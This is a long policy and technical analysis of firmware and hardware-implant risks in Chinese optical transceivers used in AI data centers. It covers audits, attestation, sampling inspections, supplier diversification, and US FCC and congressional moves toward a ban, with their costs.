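The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center hardware designs, has run an audit program called SAFE since 2023. Approved outside companies review a device's firmware and publish a short report. According to NCC Group, a SAFE review has no pass or fail result and only assures buyers that the reviewer followed a standard process. Tetrel Security's *Open Compute Project* describes three levels of review. The lowest covers interfaces that an attacker can reach from outside the chip, the next adds connections between parts inside the device, and the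 highest adds physical attacks on the hardware. Even the highest level mainly tests whether an outsider can break the device's protections, so it could miss a circuit that the maker hid.

In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added SOLID, a list of security requirements that reviewers can check a device against. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes the SAFE reviews that Keysight sells, names servers, accelerators, switches and routers, network cards and disks as device types, but not optical modules. A large cloud company could still copy the relevant requirements into its contracts with module makers.

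### Signing, secure boot and attestation

Many devices check a signature when someone loads new firmware. Secure boot repeats the check every time the device starts, so it also catches firmware written to memory by another route. The Open Compute Project requires a device to store a public key securely, use it to verify the firmware's signature, and be able to revoke previously signed firmware. Without revocation, an attacker could reinstall an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw.

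Signing only the main program isn't enough. In *Securing Connectivity Starts at Power-On*, Chhodavdia warns that attackers can also alter unsigned configuration files or recovery images. In a transceiver, an altered configuration file could ruin the laser by driving it too hard, without any change to the program. Chhodavdia works for Astera Labs, which makes connection chips for AI servers.

Chhodavdia also describes a system in which the supplier and the operator must both sign the firmware. This would better protect an operator who distrusts the supplier, because neither the supplier nor an intruder in the operator's network could produce an acceptable update alone. But the operator's signature adds little protection if nobody has examined the file, and the supplier still builds the hardware that enforces the rule.

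Attestation lets the host query a device about the firmware it is running. The main standard, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), comes from the standards group DMTF and is now also an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706:2026. Hilland and Henning (2025) say in *Updates On SPDM Specifications* that SPDM should work over any kind of connection and that both ends can use the same open-source code.

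In a module that supported attestation, the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The host sends a random number.
2. A protected part of the module, its root of trust, calculates a hash of the firmware and signs it together with the number.
3. The host checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the audited version.

The random number stops the module from replaying an old response. The host would then no longer have to rely on the version number the firmware reports. It would still have to trust the root of trust, so a cautious buyer might want that part to come from a different company.

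There is no common standard yet for auditing ordinary modules. CMIS 5.3 has only one security feature, which is optional. The maker installs a certificate containing the module's serial number, product number and public key, and the module proves that it holds the matching private key. This is a good defense against counterfeits that only copy a trusted brand's name, but it doesn't check the firmware, so a genuine module with an implant would pass.

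OIF's list of current projects, *Physical and Link Layer Working Group/Physical Layer User Group Working Group*, describes several tiers of security for CMIS as still to come. PIC Magazine reported two new agreements from OIF's August 2026 meeting, and neither was about security.

An operator can often verify the host without being able to verify the optical module plugged into it. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM support for several generations of its network cards and for an NVLink chip, but not for optical modules. Cisco (2025) describes routers that compare hashes for their main chips with values recorded at the factory and do not start if they differ.

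Long-distance modules may catch up first, because some are starting to encrypt traffic themselves, and the hardware that protects the encryption keys might also support attestation. Marvell is adding MACsec to its DSPs for these modules and says this also provides a root of trust for managing keys and securing startup. OIF (2026) has begun a white paper on MACsec in 1.6-terabit modules and cites demand for encryption inside modules as one reason for its work on CMIS security.

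### Why clean firmware can run on a bad chip

Firmware controls a chip's circuits, but a hidden circuit can act without instructions from the firmware, so reviewers could read every line of code and find nothing wrong. Attestation would also miss the circuit, since the firmware's hash would be correct.

Such a circuit can be as small as a single logic gate. One example is A2, a malicious circuit described in a 2016 paper by Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues, which the FCC cites in its July order. A2 collects a little electric charge whenever a nearby wire switches. When an unusual burst of switching builds up enough charge, A2 changes one stored bit, which can be enough to give an attacker control of a processor. Normal tests would probably never produce such a burst.

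Yang and colleagues built A2 into a simple processor, not a transceiver's DSP. A similar circuit could shut down a DSP, but it is far too small to search 800 gigabits of traffic per second. Circuits for stealing data have to be bigger, so an inspector has a better chance of finding them.

### Inspecting the hardware

The simplest inspection is a teardown, in which a technician opens a module and compares its circuit board with photographs and a parts list for a trusted example. This should reveal an added chip, an antenna or an unexpectedly large memory, but not an altered chip in a normal package. To check for that, a laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare it with the original design. For most DSPs, only the American supplier has that design.

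X-ray imaging can show an extra chip or unusual wiring without opening the module, and a series of images from different angles can separate the board's layers. The module's metal housing makes the images less clear. Ordinary X-ray machines can't show the individual transistors in a modern DSP, and no X-ray shows what the firmware does.

Measurements of a working module can reveal some implants. A chip that reads packets uses extra power and gives off heat. A laboratory can also look for radio signals, extra wavelengths of light or packets that the host never sent. These tests work best while the implant is active. Malicious firmware that waits on a timer uses almost no extra power and might do nothing unusual for years.

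Researchers have also tried to identify optical equipment by tiny physical differences that are hard to copy. *Coherent transceiver architecture enabling data transmission and optical identification* (Civelli, Secondini and colleagues, 2024) proposes a long-distance transceiver that briefly stops sending data and sweeps its laser across a range of frequencies. Imperfections in the half-meter fiber attached to the other transceiver scatter some light back in a pattern unique to that fiber. By the paper's formula, a 25-gigahertz sweep gives a signature of about 250 bits.

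In simulations, the check interrupted data for less than a tenth of a millisecond at distances under 10 kilometers and almost never made a mistake. But Civelli and colleagues assumed that the laser's noise could be corrected perfectly. Someone also has to record the correct signature in advance, so the method could show that an intruder had swapped a module after installation, but not that the factory had tampered with it before the recording.

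The monitoring circuit that Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues designed has a similar limit. It records how light passes through an optical chip when the system first starts, and later reports any large deviation. It might detect an implant that activates later, but it would record the effects of an already active one as normal. The prototype circuit used about 200 milliwatts, which is low enough for a module, but no maker seems to sell a module that includes it.

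### How many modules to inspect

An operator can't take apart every module, so it has to inspect a random sample. If a share *p* of all modules contains an implant, the chance that one randomly chosen module is clean is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* modules are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered module, that number has to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

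| Share of modules altered | Modules to inspect |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

When the share *p* is small, *n* is roughly 3 divided by *p*. X-raying the 2,995 modules in the third row would take about 500 hours at ten minutes each, which a large cloud company could manage. Taking them apart would destroy them, which would cost about $3 million at an assumed price of $1,000 each, before any laboratory work.

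A clean sample doesn't rule out a targeted attack. If all 2,995 sampled modules were clean, the operator could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 modules were altered. In Corning's design with 64,512 modules, as many as 64 could still be altered. If an attacker altered only ten modules in that design, the operator would have to inspect about 16,700 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

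The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every altered module they examine. If they recognized only half, they would need a sample of about 6,000 to find an implant that is present in 1 of every 1,000 modules. If their method couldn't detect the implant at all, no sample would be large enough.

Sampling is therefore much more likely to detect mass sabotage than spying on a few links. A supplier that wanted to disable a large part of a data center would have to alter many of the modules there, so if the operator thoroughly examined the firmware of a few dozen, at least one would probably be an altered module. The operator should pick the samples itself, from every shipment, because a dishonest supplier would send clean ones.

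### Limiting what the host accepts

An operator can protect its hosts without knowing whether any module is bad. The host should treat all data from a module as untrusted. This is easy for ordinary reads, which the standard has generally limited to eight bytes since 2021. The command channel used for updates allows replies of up to 120 bytes in one area of memory and 2,048 in another. The host should check the reply length a module reports against these limits before copying any data. Linux lacked this check until 2026.

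The software that reads modules should also have as few rights on the host as possible, so that an attacker who takes it over can't immediately control the machine. Monitoring systems rarely need the memory pages that makers reserve for their own use, and an operator that doesn't collect them closes one of the easier routes for leaking a stolen password.

Blocking firmware updates by default causes little disruption. In *Method to update firmware of the transceiver/cable inserted on the Nvidia Switch*, NVIDIA's support staff told a user who asked for an update tool that module updates are unusual and that customers should install them only to fix critical bugs. NVIDIA does offer a tool for updating transceivers remotely through some of its switches and network cards, but an operator could keep it disabled except during an approved repair.

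The block is stronger if the host allows writes only to a short list of approved memory locations, because a module may accept its maker's own update commands as well as the standard ones. Ideally, a separate controller or the network card's firmware would enforce the list, since an intruder with administrator rights could turn off a rule in the operating system.

When an update is necessary, operators can introduce it in stages. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure* has separate commands for downloading new firmware and activating it, so an operator can distribute a file widely and activate it on a few modules at a time. An operator with several parallel networks could guard against an implant that activates after a delay by keeping one network on the previous version for months, so that a malicious update couldn't stop all of them at once. However, known flaws would remain in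 that network for longer.

Staging could also help if the supplier had programmed the firmware at the factory to make modules fail after a fixed number of running hours. An operator could switch on a few modules of each model three months before the rest. Those modules would fail first, giving the operator about three months to respond.

### Spotting a pattern of failures

An operator that loses modules to sabotage needs to realize quickly that the failures have a common cause. NVIDIA's switches can list each module's vendor, part number and serial number. The operator could combine this list with running hours and firmware versions to see whether the failing modules have something in common.

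If 1% of modules fail each year, as assumed earlier, a cluster with 64,512 modules loses fewer than two a day on average. If failures were independent, an alarm triggered by nine or more failures in a day would go off by chance about once in 30 years. It would go off more often in practice because some failures share a cause, such as a broken cooling system, but staff could check for those causes within hours.

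Many modules also provide early warnings. CMIS has optional readings for the laser's temperature, the current in its cooler, and the lowest, highest and average error rates over a period the host chooses. A module may measure its errors every 1 or 10 milliseconds, so these error rates can capture bursts that a slower check would miss. The module's firmware could falsify these readings, so they can't replace the hosts' own error counts.

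### Mixing suppliers and keeping spares

Buying from several makers limits how many modules one of them can disable, but the arrangement of the modules matters almost as much as the number of makers. Suppose one maker supplies half of the modules, the operator installs them at random, and all of that maker's modules fail. A link needs both its modules to work, so 75% of the links would go down. If the operator had used the same maker at both ends of each link, only 50% would.

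Redundant paths should use modules from different makers. In a cluster with four parallel networks, an operator could buy each network's switch modules from a different maker and lose only a quarter of the capacity between switches if one maker's modules failed. This doesn't protect the module in a GPU's network card, which may serve all four networks. For those modules, the operator should use one maker throughout each group of servers that trains together. If two makers each supplied half of the groups and one maker's modules failed, the other half of the groups could continue. If the two makers' modules were mixed at random, only one four-GPU server in 16 would keep all of its connections.

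Modules sold under different brands may come from the same maker, and modules from different makers may use the same DSP. Operators of InfiniBand networks have less choice, since NVIDIA's *Firmware Compatible Products* excludes unapproved modules from support. Each additional model also needs testing, and non-Chinese modules are scarce.

Spares from another maker are easier to arrange because an operator needs fewer of them. Six months of ordinary failures in Corning's design would use about 320 spares, while replacing 5% of all modules would take 3,226. At $1,000 each, the larger stock would cost about $3.2 million, a small part of the price of 18,432 GPUs. That stock wouldn't be enough if a supplier that made a third of the modules disabled all of them, but the operator could install the spares in network cards first, where a failure does the most damage. The spares must use the same type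 of optical signal as the modules they replace, and the operator should test them in advance.

### Modules without a DSP and optics inside the switch

Linear modules make spying harder because they have no DSP. Gazettabyte's *Adtran breaks the 1W barrier with 800G linear pluggable optics* describes an 800-gigabit module that uses 0.8 watts and reaches 500 meters. To read traffic in such a module, a supplier would have to add a chip fast enough to decode the signal, and the extra power use would be hard to hide. But the design does little to prevent sabotage, because firmware can still turn off the laser. Some switches also can't use linear modules because they can't clean up the signal well enough.

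Co-packaged optics, which are built into the switch, would eliminate 46,080 of the 64,512 plug-in modules in Corning's design. The other 18,432 are in network cards and would remain unless the servers changed too. Because the switch maker would choose and test most of the optics, the buyer would have fewer companies to examine, but each would be more important.

Some co-packaged designs keep their lasers in separate plug-in units so that technicians can replace them. OIF has published a management standard for these units, so they can still have firmware and a management interface. They supply steady light that doesn't yet carry data, which makes them useless for reading traffic. But one unit may supply several links, and a malicious unit could shut down every link it supplies.

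OIF is also working on larger modules that sit near the main chip, with capacities of up to 12.8 terabits per second. A 12.8-terabit module would carry as much traffic as sixteen 800-gigabit modules, so each failure would disrupt more traffic. Neither design justifies replacing a working network for security alone, though security could reasonably influence what an operator buys next.

### Which measures to take first

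The table ranks the measures by how much protection a large operator could get now for the money. The order is a judgment, and an operator that fears spying more than sabotage would rank hardware inspection higher.

| Rank | Measure | Main harm addressed | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strict checks on module data; current host software | Infection of the host | Low | Available, but hard to verify in closed software |
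| 2 | Blocked and staged updates | Malicious or faulty new firmware | Low | Available on many hosts |
| 3 | Alarms for related failures | Sabotage, by shortening the disruption | Low | Mostly needs better use of existing data |
| 4 | Tested spares from another maker | Sabotage | Moderate | Available, but supply is tight |
| 5 | Firmware review with a matching build | Timers, hidden commands and flaws | Moderate | Possible by contract |
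| 6 | Different makers on redundant paths | Sabotage by one supplier | Moderate to high | Limited by supply and approved models |
| 7 | Secure boot and attestation | Unauthorized firmware | Low per module once common | No common standard for ordinary modules |
| 8 | Inspection of hardware samples | Added chips and radios | High | Available in specialist laboratories |
| 9 | Modules without a DSP | Reading of traffic | Low if bought new | Early products |
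| 10 | Co-packaged optics | Tampering with switch modules | High | Early, and repairs are harder |

Smaller operators can take the first four measures, though they may depend on their switch maker for some of the software. They are unlikely to persuade Innolight to show them its source code. The large cloud companies could, since they buy most of its modules. They could share the cost by commissioning one review of each common model and publishing a hash of the reviewed firmware. Any buyer whose supplier provided the firmware file could then check it against the hash, even without seeing the source code.

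## What have governments done, and would a ban reduce the risk?

The United States had not banned Chinese optical transceivers as of November 2026, but the FCC was working on a ban on imports of new models. Such a ban would gradually reduce the number of modules that a Chinese supplier could sabotage. It would do nothing about modules already in use, or about accidental flaws in modules from other countries. If it took effect before non-Chinese makers had expanded production, some data centers would have idle GPUs while they waited for modules.

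### From the Pentagon's list to a draft ban

In October 2025, the Pentagon told Congress that Innolight and Eoptolink, the two largest Chinese makers, belonged on its 1260H list of Chinese military companies. The list it published on June 8, 2026 included Innolight.

The listing restricts the Pentagon's purchases but leaves private companies free to buy. Under a defense law passed in 2023, the Pentagon can't sign new contracts with listed companies after June 30, 2026, and a year later it must also stop buying their goods through other companies. The law exempts components, which may well include a transceiver inside a larger system.

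Meanwhile, the FCC tightened its rules for companies on its own Covered List, which did not include Innolight. On June 26, it moved to bar imports of those companies' older, already approved models, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026). On July 22, it adopted the order on components.

On August 4, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting an import ban on new models of Chinese transceivers. The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* describes the proposal as a narrower version of an earlier draft that covered Chinese data center devices in general. Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16% the next day. On August 13, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group for technology companies, asked the FCC not to restrict transceivers.

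In mid-September, the FCC had not dropped its draft import ban, although news reports made it look as if it had. The Korean news site iNews24, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the FCC's final rules on equipment authorization did not include transceivers. Lee and Cheng (2026) reported the same in the trade paper Digitimes, in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs as NPO, CPO battle*. But those rules concerned companies on the Covered List and were separate from the draft ban.

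In Congress, a bipartisan group introduced a bill on September 25 to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive government systems, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026). Sputnik's *美议员寻求将中国数据中心技术排除在敏感政府系统之外* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Reuters story, names the sponsors as Republicans John Cornyn and Dave McCormick and Democrats John Fetterman and Ruben Gallego. It adds that the bill is aimed mainly at Innolight and Eoptolink. The bill would apply only to the government's most sensitive national security systems, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *McCormick, Fetterman cosponsor bill to prevent Chinese-made optical transceivers from being used* (2026).

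The latest news story, Reuters' *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (AsiaOne, November 11, 2026), reports that Microsoft and several other companies met White House officials in the weeks after the August report to warn about supply. Morgan Stanley had told clients in October that the ban might cover only 3.2-terabit-per-second modules, and two of Reuters' sources confirmed that the government was considering this. The fastest modules in wide use carry half as much. Morgan Stanley expects production of the 3.2-terabit modules to increase in 2028 and widespread installation in 2029, so a ban limited to them would have almost no effect on data centers built before then.

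Governments in Europe and Asia have written broader rules about suppliers. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would let the EU restrict high-risk foreign suppliers in 18 critical sectors. Since 2021, India has required telecom companies to buy new network equipment from sources the government trusts. Since 2024, Japan has reviewed important equipment before operators of critical infrastructure install it. The government can ask an operator to change its plan instead of simply approving or refusing it.

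### How the Covered List works

Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List can't get it. Models that already have authorization normally stay legal, but any new model or variant needs its own authorization, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains.

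The protection for older models may not last, so data center companies may not be able to keep buying old Innolight models indefinitely. In October 2025, the FCC created a procedure to stop further imports of models it had already authorized, while letting owners keep using theirs. The restrictions on Huawei grew in stages. The FCC listed Huawei's equipment in 2021 and stopped authorizing the company's new models in 2022, according to Reuters' *Trump administration proposes expanding Chinese tech gear crackdown* (2026). The June 2026 action then covered Huawei's older models.

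The FCC can add a company to the list only after a determination from Congress, the Commerce Department, or a national security agency or group of agencies. The equipment must also be able to expose users' data, let someone disrupt a network remotely, or otherwise pose an unacceptable security risk. That last category is broad enough to include a module with a hidden timer.

Guancha's *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says that many analysts have confused the Covered List with limits on government purchases. The best-known purchasing limit is Section 889 of a 2018 defense law, which bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei and four other Chinese companies. The September bill would place a similar limit on transceivers.

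The 1260H list, which is based on military ties, is separate from both, and the law does not automatically move a company from it to the Covered List. The Pentagon is one of the agencies whose determinations count for the Covered List, but to make one about Innolight, it would have to find that the company's equipment poses an unacceptable risk.

Until December 2025, the Covered List named particular companies. The government has since added whole categories of foreign-made products: drones, consumer routers, and, in July 2026, inverters and advanced robots. Badgi (2026) examines this shift in *The FCC Covered List*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The law firm Steptoe says that listing a category effectively bans new models from the market. The government could therefore restrict transceivers either by naming Innolight or by listing transceivers made in certain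 places.

### What the July order covers

The July order extended the Covered List's restrictions from finished devices to parts. The FCC will not authorize a device containing a "logic-bearing hardware component" made by a listed company if it would refuse the same device made entirely by that company. For example, it would refuse a new American switch with a built-in Huawei transceiver, because it would refuse a switch made by Huawei.

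The FCC defines such a component as "any device, system, module, sub-assembly, integrated circuit, or other physical component" that meets at least one of two tests:

- it uses digital techniques, and it generates and uses timing signals at more than 9,000 pulses per second;
- it generates and uses radio-frequency energy to process data, for instance to compute, store or transfer it.

Most of this wording comes from the FCC's older definition of a digital device. The FCC chose the threshold of 9,000 pulses per second because it regulates radio interference only above that frequency, so the threshold does not indicate how dangerous a part is. Housings, simple resistors and connectors fall outside the definition because they contain no digital logic.

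An ordinary transceiver easily passes the first test, because the clock in its microcontroller typically runs at millions of pulses per second. Even a linear module without a DSP would pass, since it has a microcontroller. The definition doesn't name transceivers, but two of the comments the FCC cites in support of the order do. If anyone disputes whether a part qualifies, the FCC's engineering office can decide.

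However, the order applies only if the part's maker is on the Covered List, so it doesn't affect Innolight's modules. The FCC had considered covering every company under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, which would have included all Chinese module makers. It decided against this for now because it had little supporting evidence and commenters described enormous practical difficulties. The order also excludes companies whose products are on the list only because they are made abroad.

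The order does not cover firmware on its own either. The FCC left the question open, citing a lack of support in the comments and the difficulty of enforcement. This is a serious gap for transceivers, because changing the firmware is the easiest way to sabotage them. The order would restrict a module made by a listed company, including its firmware, but not another company's module that runs firmware written by a listed company.

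The FCC has also proposed, but not yet required, bills of materials, which list the parts and software in a product. It rejected the argument that companies can't trace their components and noted that federal guidelines already recommend such lists. Until the FCC requires them, a company that doesn't know who made a part may not discover that it has broken the rule.

The order affects only new authorizations. Devices already authorized can stay on sale, and the FCC exempted applications filed before the rule took effect.

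### Three ways to write a ban

A ban could be based on who makes a module, where it is made, whether the model is new, or a combination of these. The August draft, as Reuters described it, would cover only new Chinese models, but it is unclear whether "Chinese" refers to the company or the factory.

| | Ban by company | Ban by place of production | Ban on new models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed modules | Stay in use | Stay in use | Stay in use; operators can buy more of the same model |
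| Relabeled products | Ban applies, if the FCC can find out who made them | Ban applies if the factory is in a banned place | Older models stay legal; a new brand name might count as a new model |
| Chinese-owned factories abroad | Ban applies to subsidiaries | Ban misses them if it covers only China | Older models stay legal wherever the factory is |
| Non-Chinese modules with flaws | No effect | No effect if the factory is in a permitted place | No effect if the ban covers only Chinese models |

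A ban by company fits the security concern best, because it targets whoever writes the firmware. It would also resolve most of Cignal AI's questions about relabeled and foreign-assembled modules. The FCC's rules count subsidiaries and affiliates as part of a listed company, so if Innolight were listed, a TeraHop module from Thailand would count as an Innolight product. Since October 2025, the rules have also covered a listed company's equipment when it is rebranded or when the company did only part of the manufacturing.

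A ban on specific companies leaves other suppliers free to sell. If the government banned only Innolight and Eoptolink, other Chinese suppliers would have a strong reason to expand, and American buyers short of modules would have a strong reason to buy from them.

Under the July order, the wording of a listing would determine whether the FCC could authorize new switches with Innolight optics built in. The FCC would have to refuse them if the government listed all of Innolight's communications equipment, but could still authorize them if the government listed only Innolight's transceivers. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, considers the fate of such switches an important question and notes that a ban could also cover co-packaged optics.

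A ban based on where modules are made is easier to check at the border, but the place of production does not reliably show who controls the firmware. If the ban covered only factories in China, Innolight could ship the same modules with the same firmware from Thailand. If it covered every foreign country, as the router listing does, it would also stop modules that American companies assemble in Asia, and those companies would need exemptions. The government has granted temporary exemptions for routers from Netgear, Adtran and Amazon, among others.

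Even the broadest ban based on where modules are made would allow a Chinese company to build them in the United States. Mondaq, a legal news site, raises the possibility that the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel could build drones there or license their designs to an American producer. The government addressed this in December 2025 by listing foreign-made drones as a category and separately listing equipment from particular companies, wherever they make it. It could do the same for transceivers.

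A ban on new models causes the least disruption, but it wouldn't stop a supplier from adding an implant to particular units or a firmware version of a model the FCC has already approved. Innolight could keep selling an old model with new, malicious firmware. The ban might also stop Innolight from selling a safer version, because a redesigned module would need an authorization the company couldn't get.

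Customs officers could also have trouble telling old models from new ones. A company can usually authorize equipment such as switches by testing it and declaring that it complies, and the FCC has so far only proposed a register of products authorized this way.

None of the three designs would remove modules already in data centers. The router listing didn't recall any routers, and owners could still receive firmware updates, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Firewall Up* (2026). The FCC had to waive its own rules to allow those updates, and the waiver expires in 2029. Transceivers would need a similar waiver for their makers to keep fixing flaws in existing models.

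### What a ban would gain

The main advantage of a ban over an audit is that a supplier can't sabotage modules it doesn't sell, while an audit might miss a hidden circuit or examine the wrong shipment. A ban would also reduce the danger that China could stop deliveries in a crisis, but only by ending those deliveries beforehand.

Supporters of a ban can also argue that individual buyers have too little reason to act. A cloud company that switches suppliers pays the whole cost, but if many data centers failed at once, much of the harm would fall on their customers and on the country. The company may therefore accept more risk than the government would. Non-Chinese makers may also hesitate to build factories if customers can return to cheaper Chinese modules as soon as the shortage ends. A ban would assure those makers of demand.

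The House committee on China wrote that a company on the Pentagon's list "should not be wiring America's data centres", AsiaOne reported.

A ban would reduce the risk slowly, partly because every link has two modules. If 60% of a cluster's modules were Chinese and the operator had installed them at random, 84% of the links would contain at least one. Halving the Chinese share to 30% would reduce that figure only to 51%. Pairing the remaining Chinese modules with each other, or using them only in older clusters, would reduce it further.

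Data centers usually buy new modules when they move to faster links, so a ban on new models would eventually remove most Chinese modules without forcing anyone to replace working equipment. That is a good reason to start with the next generation. But if the ban covered only 3.2-terabit modules, Chinese suppliers could sell 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit ones for years, and a buyer could use two 1.6-terabit modules in place of each banned one. The largest AI data centers now under construction would probably still depend on Chinese modules in the early 2030s.

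### What it would cost

The modules are cheap compared with the equipment that uses them. If a GPU and its share of the server cost $40,000 and lasted five years, the 18,432 GPUs in Corning's design would lose about $12 million in value every month. After a little over five months of sitting idle, the loss would exceed the price of all 64,512 modules at $1,000 each.

John Miller, ITI's general counsel, told Reuters that a ban threatened to "grind to a halt" the construction of data centers, because cloud companies had already bought chips that would be useless without transceivers. Li (2026), in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out*, also warned of higher costs, delayed clusters and idle GPUs. Microsoft has a financial interest in whether there is a ban, with 35 American data centers under construction and another 134 planned, but anyone who understood the supply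 problem would have reason to be concerned.

The warning of a shortage is convincing if the ban is immediate and covers all Chinese modules. It is less convincing for the August draft, which would let companies keep buying existing models. Science and Technology Daily's *Banning New Chinese-made Optical Transceivers Is a Blunder* (2026) argues that American makers can't replace the Chinese volume within 12 to 24 months. If that estimate is right, a ban that took effect in 2028 or 2029 would avoid most of the shortage, provided American makers started expanding now.

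The router listing shows how quickly a shortage can force the government to relax a restriction. The listing took effect in March 2026, and in May the FCC began granting one-year waivers so that companies that couldn't get enough of the original parts for existing consumer routers could use different ones.

China could also retaliate. Cignal AI points to China's rare earth export controls, which could stop production of optical isolators, small parts that keep reflected light out of a laser. Restrictions could also affect indium phosphide, which is used to make many high-speed lasers. Non-Chinese module makers need both, so retaliation could reduce supply from the companies expected to replace Chinese suppliers.

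Cignal AI adds that the United States has little leverage in return. This seems too pessimistic, since Chinese modules depend on American DSPs. But if Washington withheld the DSPs, American data centers would not get the modules they are waiting for.

### Encryption and audits instead

Encryption, firmware reviews and spare modules would reduce the risk sooner than a ban on new models, because operators can use them with the modules they already have. They also help against flaws in American modules and intruders with no connection to China. If the host encrypts the traffic, banning the supplier adds very little protection against spying.

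A ban is more useful against sabotage than against eavesdropping, because encryption can't prevent sabotage. Spares from another maker would limit the damage, but a ban would make them harder to get in the short term because non-Chinese modules would become even scarcer.

The FCC is also not well suited to requiring the technical measures, because its equipment rules determine which products companies can sell, not whether an operator turns on encryption or stocks spares. Government agencies could require these measures in their contracts with cloud companies. The Commerce Department already has some power to allow foreign technology on condition that the buyer reduces the risk. In June, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) announced a bill that would strengthen the legal basis for the department's authority over such technology.

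A sensible policy would probably start with the Senate's narrow purchasing limit. The most sensitive government systems need far fewer modules than the cloud companies do, so non-Chinese makers should be able to supply them, and agencies could replace the Chinese modules they already have. For commercial data centers, the government could require encryption and firmware reviews now and announce a later date for a ban on specific companies. It should base that date on how fast other makers expand, and the ban should include 1.6-terabit modules if supply allows. If a supplier refused a firmware review in the meantime, that would be a better reason to restrict it than its nationality alone.
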